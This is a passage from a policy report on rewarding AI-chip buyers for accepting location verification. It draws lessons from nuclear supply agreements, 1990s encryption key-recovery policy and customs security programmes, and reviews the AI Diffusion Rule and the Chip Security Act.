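It is unclear how good Saudi Arabia's alternative to US supply was. According to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), Saudi Arabia long argued that it could partner with countries that have different non-proliferation standards. But the Arms Control Association says that neither Russia nor China has supplied it with enrichment technology, despite existing nuclear cooperation. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines discourage such sales to countries without the Additional Protocol. Russia also prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, so it would lose business if a customer made its own. A threat to buy elsewhere can evidently win concessions even when the other supplier might not offer the same thing.

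The deal could still face problems. The day after the administration announced it, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia did not respond. The text sent to Congress contains no such condition. In early December 2026, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to take effect later that month, but warned that the incoming Democratic Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

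Concessions to one buyer also affect the others. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation specialist at Harvard, told NPR that Iran would be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia had not. The UAE's agreement promises it terms at least as favourable as those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so it now has grounds to ask for changes. A similar promise to chip buyers would reassure early joiners that they would gain nothing by waiting. It would also mean the seller gives up much more with each concession to a holdout, because everyone else could claim it.

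Russia has become the leading exporter of reactors. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* attributes this to Moscow's need to compete for influence after the Cold War and to a political system that protected the nuclear industry from domestic opposition. Russian reactors come with IAEA safeguards, but Moscow doesn't ask buyers to renounce enrichment, and it offers generous financing. It lent Egypt about $25 billion for the plant at El Dabaa, and in Turkey the state company Rosatom owns the plant and sells its electricity. For a country that couldn't otherwise afford a reactor, a loan of that size is a bigger inducement than anything in an American section 123 agreement.

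### What the statistics show

Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons programmes more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) covers more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. It finds that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced military disputes. Fuhrmann argues that trained staff and working equipment make a bomb look cheaper and more feasible to a government that later feels threatened.

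Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), attributed the danger to a narrower class of help, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants, weapons designs and weapons-grade material. Other critics pointed out that most countries with civilian agreements never sought a bomb. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants weapons has a reason to seek civilian help.

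Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied nuclear power programmes rather than cooperation agreements and concluded that the link to weapons was overstated. A power programme gives a country more technical capacity, but it also attracts attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Miller's result may differ from Fuhrmann's partly because they counted different things, since many agreements cover training or research without leading to a power station. The number of weapons programmes is also small enough that reclassifying a few countries could change the estimates.

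This suggests that a long relationship with a supplier can restrain a buyer even though the technology could help it build a bomb. Selling chips carries a similar but more direct risk. Civilian nuclear help is at most a step towards a bomb, while a governed chip can already do everything that an otherwise identical ungoverned chip can. If the buyer later defeats the controls, it needs no further technology to misuse the chip.

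The evidence on penalties is more encouraging. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new set of American sanctions cases, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons programme that was already under way, but they appear to have deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. The countries that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so a list of sanctions actually imposed understates how well the policy works.

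Adverse selection arises here too, but this time it can make an effective threat look useless to an analyst who studies only prosecutions. If a credible threat of losing chip supply deters most neoclouds from serving smugglers, the remaining prosecutions will involve the firms that cared least about American supply. But the sanctions Miller studied also put trade, aid and military ties at risk, so the threat of losing chips alone would presumably deter fewer buyers.

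Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States could not have done this alone. In their account, it colluded with the Soviet Union to force a few states to comply, which was feasible because most others joined willingly. They document this cooperation in the treaty negotiations and find support in a dataset of how the two superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the system substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

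Historians disagree more about why the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on non-proliferation than about whether they did. In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the military parity that pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. On either explanation, both had strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Coe criticises Miller's work for neglecting the Soviet role. If Soviet cooperation was essential, the nuclear record is weaker evidence of what American sanctions could achieve with chips.

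### How far the comparison holds for chips

The agreement on chip imports that Belfield proposes, called the Secure Chips Agreement, borrows directly from Article III of the NPT. Its international AI agency would set standards and check them, as the IAEA does, and would also help countries share in the benefits of AI. Belfield would build the system in four steps:

1. Give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies.
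2. Record who is responsible for each chip along the way, and check suppliers and data centres at random.
3. Require hardware security features, such as location verification.
4. Withhold large quantities of advanced chips from countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

Belfield's plan benefits from the small number of chip suppliers. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. The plan needs the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to take part, and they are all allies or partners. Their control of the supply chain gives them leverage only while Western chips keep their lead.

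Coe and Vaynman's argument depends on the second superpower helping to enforce the rules, but China is the main target of the chip controls and wants its own companies to replace American suppliers. A nuclear buyer that rejected American terms in the 1980s usually found that the Soviet Union wanted safeguards too, while a chip buyer that rejects them today may find Huawei eager to sell. China could still decide that it wants limits on who obtains powerful AI hardware, but it is unlikely to begin by joining a cartel against its own exports.

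Chips also create a different kind of dependence from reactors. A reactor can run for 60 years but typically needs fresh fuel every one to two years, so a cut-off eventually stops it unless the owner has a stockpile or another supplier. A chip needs no fuel, so it can keep working after a cut-off. If a data centre bought its chips evenly over five years and retires each at five years old, 60% of them would still be working two years after a cut-off. Belfield points out that the owner can't stockpile against obsolescence, because rivals keep buying better chips. That worries a company racing to build the best AI model much more than a ministry that wants a reliable computer. Offline licensing would make chips more like reactors, because they would need renewed licences to keep running, and buyers would fear interruption as India did at Tarapur.

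Nuclear material is easier to inspect than computing power. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and it can weigh and measure what a plant has declared. Computing leaves no residue to weigh, and a chip in its declared location may still be doing forbidden work. Chips would be easier to return, however, because a few lorries could carry a room full of them. Section 123 gives the United States a right to demand its nuclear exports back if a country without nuclear weapons tests a nuclear device, but there is no practical way to return a reactor that has been running for years.

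Who carries out the checks matters as much as the checks themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls the IAEA comparison "instructive but imperfect" because the agency works with its members' consent and cannot switch off a reactor. Some chip designs would let the few states that control chip production, above all the United States, switch off chips, and Ansari expects importers to resist. There are proposals to share control among several governments, but none has a detailed design. The Saudi agreement suggests a simpler arrangement, in which Washington negotiates the terms and an international agency carries out the checks. A buyer might trust this arrangement more than one in which location reports go straight to Nvidia or BIS.

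Chip buyers also lack an equivalent to Article IV of the NPT, which promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology. That promise is vague, and governments have argued for decades over whether supplier restrictions break it, but members can appeal to it as a right. Export licences are discretionary, and the issuing government can withdraw them. Belfield's proposed agency would have a duty to promote access, which would partly substitute for such a right. A stronger substitute would guarantee compliant countries a minimum number of chips, which exporting governments would have to supply even in a shortage.

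Belfield accepts that the scheme could encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, antagonise China, and seem as unequal as the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others give them up. The UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their supply. Belfield replies that export controls already create most of these problems, and that an agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way in. This is a fair point about China, which has no such path now, but it is less persuasive for a Gulf state that can already get licences and would face new conditions.

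Chip suppliers might also have less time than nuclear suppliers had to correct a weak first bargain. The IAEA had no model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened. Nuclear suppliers could add full-scope safeguards 18 years after India's test because buyers still needed what they sold. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure and limit their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to become widespread. In 2024 Belfield thought a Chinese replacement for Western chips was years if not decades away. Ansari, writing in 2026, warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated long enough to get chips like these into use.

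## Easier trade in return for security features: encryption and customs programmes

Nuclear suppliers bargained mostly with governments. The closest precedent for a bargain with technology companies is American encryption policy between 1993 and 2000, when the Clinton administration offered easier exports to firms that would build in a way for officials to read encrypted data. Many firms accepted the offer but few built the access, and the government eventually eased their exports anyway. Two other programmes, one for encrypted data and one for cargo, also offer lighter controls in return for better security, and they have lasted much longer.

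### How export rules shaped products at home

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. In January 1997 it took 3.5 hours to break a 40-bit key. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys, so the same equipment would have needed about 26 years to break one.

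The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and generally refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits, though it made exceptions for banking. It did not limit domestic use, but Froomkin's *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) explains that many software companies didn't want to make two versions of a product, so Americans often got the weak export version too. Windows 95 came with no encryption. Export controls therefore gave officials influence over the domestic market without a domestic law. Conditional export rules for chips could have the same effect if chipmakers prefer to build one design for every market.

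### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the administration announced Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls. Froomkin describes it as offering "a carrot and a catch". The carrot was an 80-bit cipher certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), much stronger than the 56-bit standard that American businesses used. The catch was that the government kept a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. It worked like this:

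1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a unique key. Two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key.
2. When two Clipper telephones connected, their chips agreed on a temporary key for that call.
3. Each chip encrypted the temporary key with its own unique key, added its serial number, and encrypted the result again with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. It sent this package, called the access field, to the other chip. The call could not go ahead until both chips had received a valid one.
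4. An officer with a wiretap order recorded the call and used the family key to read the serial number. The officer then asked both agencies for their halves of the unique key, which unlocked the temporary key and so the call.

Clipper was voluntary, and although the government bought Clipper telephones for itself, the public didn't. Buyers had reasons to distrust them. The cipher was secret, so buyers could not examine it. Once officials had a chip's unique key, they could decrypt every later call on that telephone. No specific law backed the rules for releasing keys, and the agencies could change those rules at any time, perhaps without telling the public.

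A determined user could also keep the strong cipher while preventing officials from reading the calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to do this by sending a false access field that the other chip would accept. A chip buyer who collects an inducement and then defeats the check poses the same problem.

### The offer of October 1996

The administration's next versions let private companies hold the keys, and it changed the name from key escrow to key recovery. On 1 October 1996 Vice President Gore announced new export terms, set out in BIS's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996):

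| Product | Export terms |
|---|---|
| 40-bit mass-market software | Exportable, as before |
| 56-bit, without key recovery | Exportable for two years after one review, if the company committed to build key recovery |
| Any strength, with key recovery | Exportable after one review |

A company that wanted to export 56-bit products had to submit a plan for developing key recovery. It then received a six-month licence, which the government would renew if the company met its milestones. After two years, companies would no longer be allowed to export 56-bit products without key recovery. The administration also stopped classing commercial encryption as a munition and moved its licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

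The Commerce Department was pleased with the response. In the first eight months it received more than 1,000 licence applications for exports worth over $500 million. Thirty-seven companies submitted plans, and the department approved 32 and rejected none. Eight companies submitted key-recovery products for review, and the department approved three of those products.

These figures mainly show that companies wanted to export 56-bit encryption. A plan took little effort and brought an immediate reward, whereas a key-recovery product took substantial work. *Encryption*, a chapter of the Commerce Department's 1999 report on export controls, counts 1,575 approved applications worth about $2 billion in fiscal 1998, but that total includes products both with and without key recovery.

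Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and the encryption company RSA, formed a Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996, and it grew to more than 50 members. But in September 1997, RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the *New York Times* that the proposal was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. Some Alliance members also joined Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that from March 1998 lobbied against export controls and mandatory key recovery.

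In September 1998, about three months before the two years ran out, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without committing to key recovery. By then the reward had lost much of its value. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a privacy group, had shown that it could break a 56-bit key for less than $250,000. A fixed quota of AI chips would similarly lose value as rivals bought faster chips.

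Rules issued in January 2000 removed most of the remaining limits. After a technical review, companies could export retail encryption of any strength to non-government users in all but seven countries. According to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products in advance, required reports after export, and could review sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". These requirements gave officials information about the trade without adding anything to the product that a customer might object to.

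### Why key recovery failed

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled that everybody understood the policy "wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work". Richard George of the NSA disagreed and gave more weight to court rulings and public anger about privacy. The interviews took place more than 20 years later, and only about a fifth of those invited agreed to take part. Still, Reinsch and other former officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of companies that had opposed them.

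The evidence that foreign competitors were taking business is mixed. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than 56 bits. The number of products doesn't show how well they sold, and the survey had backers with a stake in its result. Americans for Computer Privacy helped pay for it, and two of its authors worked for Network Associates, which owned the strong encryption program PGP. But Network Associates had also shown how easily foreign customers could get a strong product without key recovery. In 1998 it had arranged for a Swiss firm to write its own version of PGP from a published book, which could then be sold abroad without an American export licence.

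The best example of a lost market is European internet banking. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat, a German company, had won half of that market after offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Encryption brought in at most 10% of Brokat's revenue, so American companies were losing other software sales as well. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had already found that American software still dominated, but that customers could not judge encryption for themselves and sometimes chose foreign products because they looked stronger.

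Brokat's success shows the harm of exporting weak encryption, but not whether customers rejected key recovery. On key recovery, the same advisory committee reported that foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The policy therefore hurt the reputation even of American products without key recovery. A chipmaker could suffer the same damage if verification on some models made buyers suspicious of the rest.

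The security risks of key recovery gave customers another reason to refuse it. In 1997 Hal Abelson and other cryptographers warned that key recovery "introduces a new and vulnerable path to the unauthorized recovery of data", in a report quoted by the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. A store of spare keys would attract thieves, and whoever ran it would have to release keys quickly to many police forces without being fooled by an impostor. Jarvis and Martin think such arguments had little effect on officials, who could accept some extra risk in return for access. But a bank choosing between two products would have good reason to prefer the one without a spare key.

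Distrust of the key holder was easier to reduce for some uses than for others. Most people in the debate expected businesses to want key recovery for stored files, because a company that loses its only key loses its data. There is less need to recover a message in transit, because the sender can send it again. The police wanted access to both. In 1998 the administration also eased exports of "recoverable" products, which usually let a company's own network administrator retrieve the data without an outside key holder. *Encryption* reports that industry promoted these products, which suggests that many companies objected less to recovery than to giving somebody else the key.

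A foreign customer also had to consider which country's officials could get the key. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that keys for products sold in Turkey, for example, could have stayed in Turkey under Turkish court orders. He said nobody looked closely at ideas like this. The administration sought an international agreement, but guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, neither endorsed nor rejected official access to keys. The European Commission expressed strong reservations in October 1997. Without wider agreement, key recovery still burdened American companies but not most of their competitors.

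Microsoft and RSA led the lobbying, much of it through trade associations. By 1999 a House bill to relax the controls had 257 co-sponsors, a majority of the chamber. The lobbying probably affected when the policy ended more than whether it did. Lobbyists mainly argued that customers would buy elsewhere, which would have been much less persuasive if there had been nothing else to buy. The court cases mattered less. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer source code is protected speech, but appeals were still under way when the policy collapsed, and a White House official who worked on encryption recalled that the cases never came up in briefings for senior officials.

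Companies also had reason to doubt that the administration would enforce the deadline. Doing so would have meant stopping 56-bit exports by companies that already had foreign customers, while stronger foreign products were spreading. But there is little direct evidence of what companies privately expected or whether they ever meant to deliver. This is the opposite of the hold-up problem, because companies could doubt that the government would apply the terms they had agreed to.

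### The administration's case

The administration argued that criminals would use recoverable encryption even if they knew officials could read their messages, just as they still used telephones despite wiretaps. It said some would build their own systems but would still have to deal with banks and airlines that used ordinary products, so key recovery could be useful without covering everyone. Officials would need court approval or other legal authority to obtain a key, and Americans would remain free to use any encryption within the United States.

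There was some truth in this. PGP was free, but most people found it too difficult to use, and several of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought it had little influence on policy for that reason. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* adds that users would not spend more money or effort on encryption than they thought the threat justified. Most would therefore use whatever encryption came with their software, so key recovery could have become common if the large software companies had built it in.

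The comparison with telephones fails in one respect, because criminals had no convenient substitute for the telephone network, while a business that disliked key recovery could buy another encryption product. Those alternatives were likely to become easier to use as the internet grew. The administration was right that foreign products did not yet threaten American dominance, but its policy could work only if that remained true until ordinary software included key recovery.

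Froomkin credits the export controls with delaying any standard, mass-market product with strong encryption, even inside the United States. But the government could not get companies to build and sell the kind of encryption product it wanted.

### An exemption for encrypted data

A later rule eased export controls on encrypted technical data. Export rules also cover technical data, such as the design of a controlled machine, so a company can break them by storing a file on a server abroad. In 2016 BIS exempted data with strong end-to-end encryption, which keeps it unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient. The State Department later copied the exemption into its rules for military technology.

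Burga reports that consultants advised companies to meet the standard, and that all the major American cloud providers now offer services that comply with it and advertise their compliance. Burga cites this as a successful precedent for conditional controls on chips. The advertising is good evidence that the providers expect customers to value the exemption, but it doesn't show how many customers use the exemption or would have encrypted their data without it.

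The encryption exemption is a better precedent for the legal method than for monitoring. Encryption protects the customer's secrets from thieves and the cloud company's staff, and it benefits the government by keeping the data from foreign spies, whereas a location check gives information to an outsider. The exemption also avoids the main fault of the 1996 offer, because it covers only data that a company has already encrypted, not data it promises to encrypt later. A chip rule could likewise grant a larger quota only for chips that already respond to checks.

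### Fewer inspections for safer cargo

The Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) applies the same kind of bargain to physical goods. US Customs and Border Protection started it in November 2001, when officials feared that terrorists might hide a weapon in a shipping container. Companies volunteer to meet security standards covering, for example, container seals, staff checks and warehouse access. In return, customs lowers the risk scores of their shipments, which usually means fewer inspections. Members can also use faster lanes at some land borders, and when their goods do need inspecting, customs tries to inspect them first.

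C-TPAT had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. It had 11,490 in September 2016, so membership has been fairly stable. Members accounted for more than 51% of US imports by value in fiscal 2023. The programme costs the government $40.5 million a year, or about $3,700 per member. Some companies may have joined because of their customers, since importers in C-TPAT must make sure that their suppliers and carriers are certified or meet the same standards. A cloud company that bought capacity only from data centres with governed chips could put similar pressure on its suppliers.

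Customs tried to measure how much members gain by comparing their inspections, delays and processing times with those of non-members, but in 2017 GAO concluded that the data were too unreliable. Customs had probably relied on such data since 2012. FedScoop reported that the results surprised the programme's director and staff, who suspected errors in the data or the formulas. Companies still generally spoke well of the programme. They could see some benefits, such as the faster lanes, and may have valued the chance of fewer inspections without knowing how large that chance was.

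It is also unclear how much security the government gets in return. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) found that customs granted reduced scrutiny before it had verified members' security. The programme now has three tiers, and customs lowers risk scores more for importers whose practices it has checked, but new members still receive some conditional benefits.

The latest figures are weak evidence that membership makes cargo more secure. Customs recorded about 215,000 security incidents, such as seizures of drugs or counterfeit goods, in the cargo supply chain in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Only about 1% involved members, who bring in more than half of imports by value. But 81% involved express delivery companies, which carry huge numbers of parcels, so share of import value is a poor basis for comparison. Customs also inspects members less often, so it has fewer chances to catch them, and its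 count left out incidents that members or field offices reported.

Enforcement has been weak. Customs guidance calls for a full investigation whenever a member is involved in an incident, but staff carried out 35 investigations for roughly 2,200 incidents. GAO found that customs took no action against one air carrier after a seizure of prescription medicine in September 2021. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before customs suspended it in October 2023. Customs readmitted it in April 2024, and it was involved in another 76 incidents by the end of September. Officials say they prefer to help members fix problems before punishing them. That may keep companies in the programme, but it also lets members keep their privileges while repeatedly breaking their commitments.

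### Useful features and available substitutes

Two factors help to explain which of these bargains lasted: whether the buyer had any use for the security feature, and whether the buyer could easily get a similar product without it.

| Feature | Use to the buyer | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper's escrowed key | None | Other encryption products, some of them free | The public refused it |
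| Key recovery for messages | Little | The same | Government dropped the condition |
| Key recovery for stored files | Restores data after a lost key | The same | Companies liked it if they held the key |
| Encryption of controlled data | Protects trade secrets | Follow the normal export rules | Cloud companies advertise it |
| C-TPAT security standards | Some protection against theft | Normal customs inspections | Members bring in over half of US imports |

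Companies were interested in recovery for stored encrypted files even though they could buy products without it, which suggests that a useful feature can attract buyers who have other choices. Nuclear inspections, by contrast, offered buyers little, but many countries accepted them because the main suppliers insisted. With so few cases, it is impossible to say how much a programme needs to be useful to buyers and how much it needs suppliers to insist on it.

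An importer that declines to join C-TPAT must still bring its goods through US customs, so the government controls both the reward for joining and the alternative. No government had that power over encryption, because anyone with an internet connection could download a strong program, and one copy could serve millions of people. AI chips fall somewhere between the two. They are expensive and few companies can make them, so buyers can't replace them as easily as they could an American encryption program. But a smuggled chip performs as well as a governed one, and a location check by itself is mostly useful to the government.

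## Export licences and quotas for verifiable chips

The US government already decides who may import advanced American chips, so it can reward buyers for accepting location checks by letting them import more chips or get them sooner. Since 2023, officials, researchers and members of Congress have drafted several versions of this arrangement, but none has been put into practice.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

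The idea goes back at least to October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits on chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In the same document, it asked the public for technical features that might justify exempting some chips from the licence requirement. In December 2024 the CNAS working paper proposed a presumption of approval for location-verified chips, meaning that officials would start from the assumption that a licence should be granted.

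A month later, the AI Diffusion Rule partly followed this approach. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then relaxed the requirement for some. Eighteen allies could import chips without limit. Another 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, faced a presumption of denial, as did Macau. All other countries, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, had to use one of several limited routes. The table combines figures from Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) and Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies in these countries.

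| Route | Allowance | Roughly, in H100s | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per company per year | 1,700 | Company stays under the limit |
| Country cap | 790 million TPP per country | 50,000 | Licence, with a presumption of approval |
| Raised country cap | Up to twice as much | 100,000 | Government makes security commitments to Washington |
| National validated end user | More than six times the country cap, for one company | Over 300,000 | BIS vets the company in advance |

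Only the last route involved location verification. Burga reports that a company applying to be a national validated end user had to be able to verify that its chips had not left the intended country, and that the rule named signal timing as one possible method. Burga calls this the most concrete recent case of a conditional export control. But the condition applied to the company, not the chip, and it was one of many. Hughes Hubbard & Reed advised applicants to overhaul their compliance programmes and reconsider any business with arms-embargoed countries.

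American companies, and some from allied countries, could apply for a different status called universal validated end user. This single authorisation would let them build data centres almost anywhere if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. A company from Abu Dhabi could not get this status, however well it tracked its chips.

The country cap would have made validated status much more valuable. Companies without it would have had to compete for what was left of their country's allowance, which Hughes Hubbard & Reed described as a race. A large data-centre company in India might therefore have accepted location checks that it would have refused if offered only a small discount.

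The small-order exception weakened this incentive because it had no countrywide limit and did not require location verification. One company's yearly allowance was worth about $42.5 million by Burga's figures, and ten shell companies could have imported 17,000 chips a year. An honest cloud company would be unlikely to build its business on shell companies, so the rule would have given its largest reward to companies that wanted to be visible while leaving an easy way to get chips for those that did not.

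The rule provides no evidence of how many companies would have accepted verification in return for a larger quota, because it was never tested in practice. Companies were due to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, and with the security requirements for validated end users from 15 January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). BIS gave up on enforcement in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, but did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies spent the time in between unsure which parts were still valid.

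### Burga's amendment

Burga's plan to tighten the small-order exception for uncertified chips includes draft legal text, which cuts their annual limit to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, and keeps the original 26.9 million TPP for chips with a "High Security" certificate. The text also lists the countries covered, which are two groups that already faced chip controls in 2023, plus India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand.

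The value of the certificate depends on how many chips a company needs. Suppose three companies in Malaysia want H100s:

| H100s wanted in a year | Uncertified chips | Certified chips |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | No licence | No licence |
| 1,000 | Licence for about 800 | No licence |
| 10,000 | Licence for about 9,800 | Licence for about 8,300 |

The middle company gains most because it avoids licensing. The smallest gains nothing, and the largest still has to apply for licences for most of its chips. Burga's change is therefore aimed at small neoclouds and the shell companies that imitate them. It would do little for a Gulf state planning a huge data centre.

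A chipmaker would get the certificate as follows:

1. It applies once for each chip model, and approval covers every identical chip. Burga contrasts this with an existing procedure that works shipment by shipment, which both BIS and industry found cumbersome.
2. It shows that the security feature works, perhaps by paying outsiders to attack it. BIS lacks the staff to do all the testing, so the burden of proof falls on the chipmaker.
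3. From 60 days after the rule's publication, a model can qualify by letting BIS and the exporter check regularly, for instance monthly, that the chip has not moved to a forbidden destination.
4. From 10 months after publication, a model can qualify by slowing down sharply when someone moves it or uses it for a forbidden purpose.
5. In either case, tampering has to be costly or leave visible traces. One way to meet this is a cost that rises with the number of chips, so that an owner can't defeat a thousand as cheaply as one.

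BIS would judge each application against these goals rather than a detailed specification, because nobody can yet write a good one for features that don't exist. That gives chipmakers freedom to invent, but a company could work on a feature for years without knowing whether BIS will accept it. BIS could also revoke a certificate if it decided that the feature no longer met the requirements, and the draft does not protect buyers who have planned orders around it.

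The draft also directs BIS to concentrate on avoiding false negatives, in which a chip is in China but appears to be elsewhere. A stricter test will produce more false alarms, and an honest owner will then have to explain why a chip that really is in Penang failed its check. Burga considers it useful to know when a chip stops responding, because inspectors can concentrate on that chip and ignore the rest. But each inspection adds to the owner's compliance costs.

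Burga does not think verification should open the Chinese market, because a determined state might defeat the checks.

BIS did not adopt the amendment, and the November 2026 rule removed the exception it would have changed. In four of the six countries that Burga named, most buyers now need a licence for every advanced chip. Letting them import 1,700 certified H100s without one would be a larger reward than in Burga's original plan, because they can now import no chips without a licence, down from 200. But it would also loosen an existing control, so the argument that certification cannot make matters worse would no longer apply.

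### The Chip Security Act

Most proposals in Congress rely on requirements, and the Chip Security Act is the main proposal for verification. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to report credible signs that someone had moved or tampered with a chip.

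The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in a revised draft from July 2025, extended the deadline to a year and allowed more ways to comply. An exporter could use timed signals or periodic inspections at the customer's site. Regular statements from a US-headquartered company that all its chips were accounted for would also count, if Commerce accepted that the company kept secure control of them. A chip with no new feature could therefore satisfy the requirement, which makes compliance easier but gives chipmakers less reason to develop better mechanisms.

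Supporters present verification as a way to sell more chips abroad. The July draft says verification could allow more flexible export controls and let more countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments". But this wording is in the "Sense of Congress" section, which states an opinion and has no legal force, and nothing in the draft requires the Commerce Department to approve larger shipments.

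The draft's operative sections contain a weaker reward. Commerce would have a year to study mechanisms that go beyond the basic requirement. If it found any worth using, it would develop incentives for companies to adopt them, potentially including faster licence processing. But another clause would require Commerce to mandate the chosen mechanisms on all covered exports within two years of finishing the study. Early adopters might get their licences sooner for a while, but then every exporter would need the same mechanism. This is close to the later tightening that buyers fear, except that buyers would know about it in advance.

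Commerce would also have to send Congress annual recommendations on whether chips with these mechanisms could go to more countries. These recommendations could eventually lead to a reward, but they wouldn't by themselves allow a neocloud in Jakarta, for example, to order chips.

The July draft only partly addresses the fear of foreign control. It states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. But it does not prohibit these controls, so Commerce could still try to impose them under other powers. The draft also allows Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. A buyer who would tolerate a rough location check might object to appearing in a foreign government's register.

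One clause of the Act addresses competition from ungoverned chips. Commerce would assess foreign rivals every year and could waive the Act's requirements if enough foreign chips were available to undermine the Act's goals. Before doing so, Commerce would have to try extending US export rules to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and give Congress at least seven days' notice with figures. The waiver would keep verification from hurting American sales, but it would end the requirement when buyers had the most ungoverned chips to choose from.

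The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that Chinese AI relies heavily on American technology and illicit purchases. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also reports that supporters pointed to criminal charges that month against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. Such cases are a good argument for checking where chips go, but they don't show that Commerce would relax its limits on everyone else if the checks improved.

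The semiconductor industry objects that a mandate could arrive before the technology is ready, and that foreign customers might stop trusting American chips. Burga partly agrees, arguing that a mandate makes sense for location checks based on functions that advanced chips already have, but that mandating unproven features could force companies to ship something expensive that doesn't work well. The July draft partly addresses these objections by allowing site inspections and more time. It does less about trust, since foreign customers may care more that Washington checks the chips at all than how it does so.

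Unlike a reward, a mandate also gives a buyer no advantage over its competitors for accepting verification, because every newly exported chip has to meet the same requirement. The buyer can no longer legally buy an American chip without verification, so it has to accept the governed chip or turn to an ungoverned alternative. A mandate may still bring more chips under oversight than a voluntary programme would, especially while the alternatives are poor.

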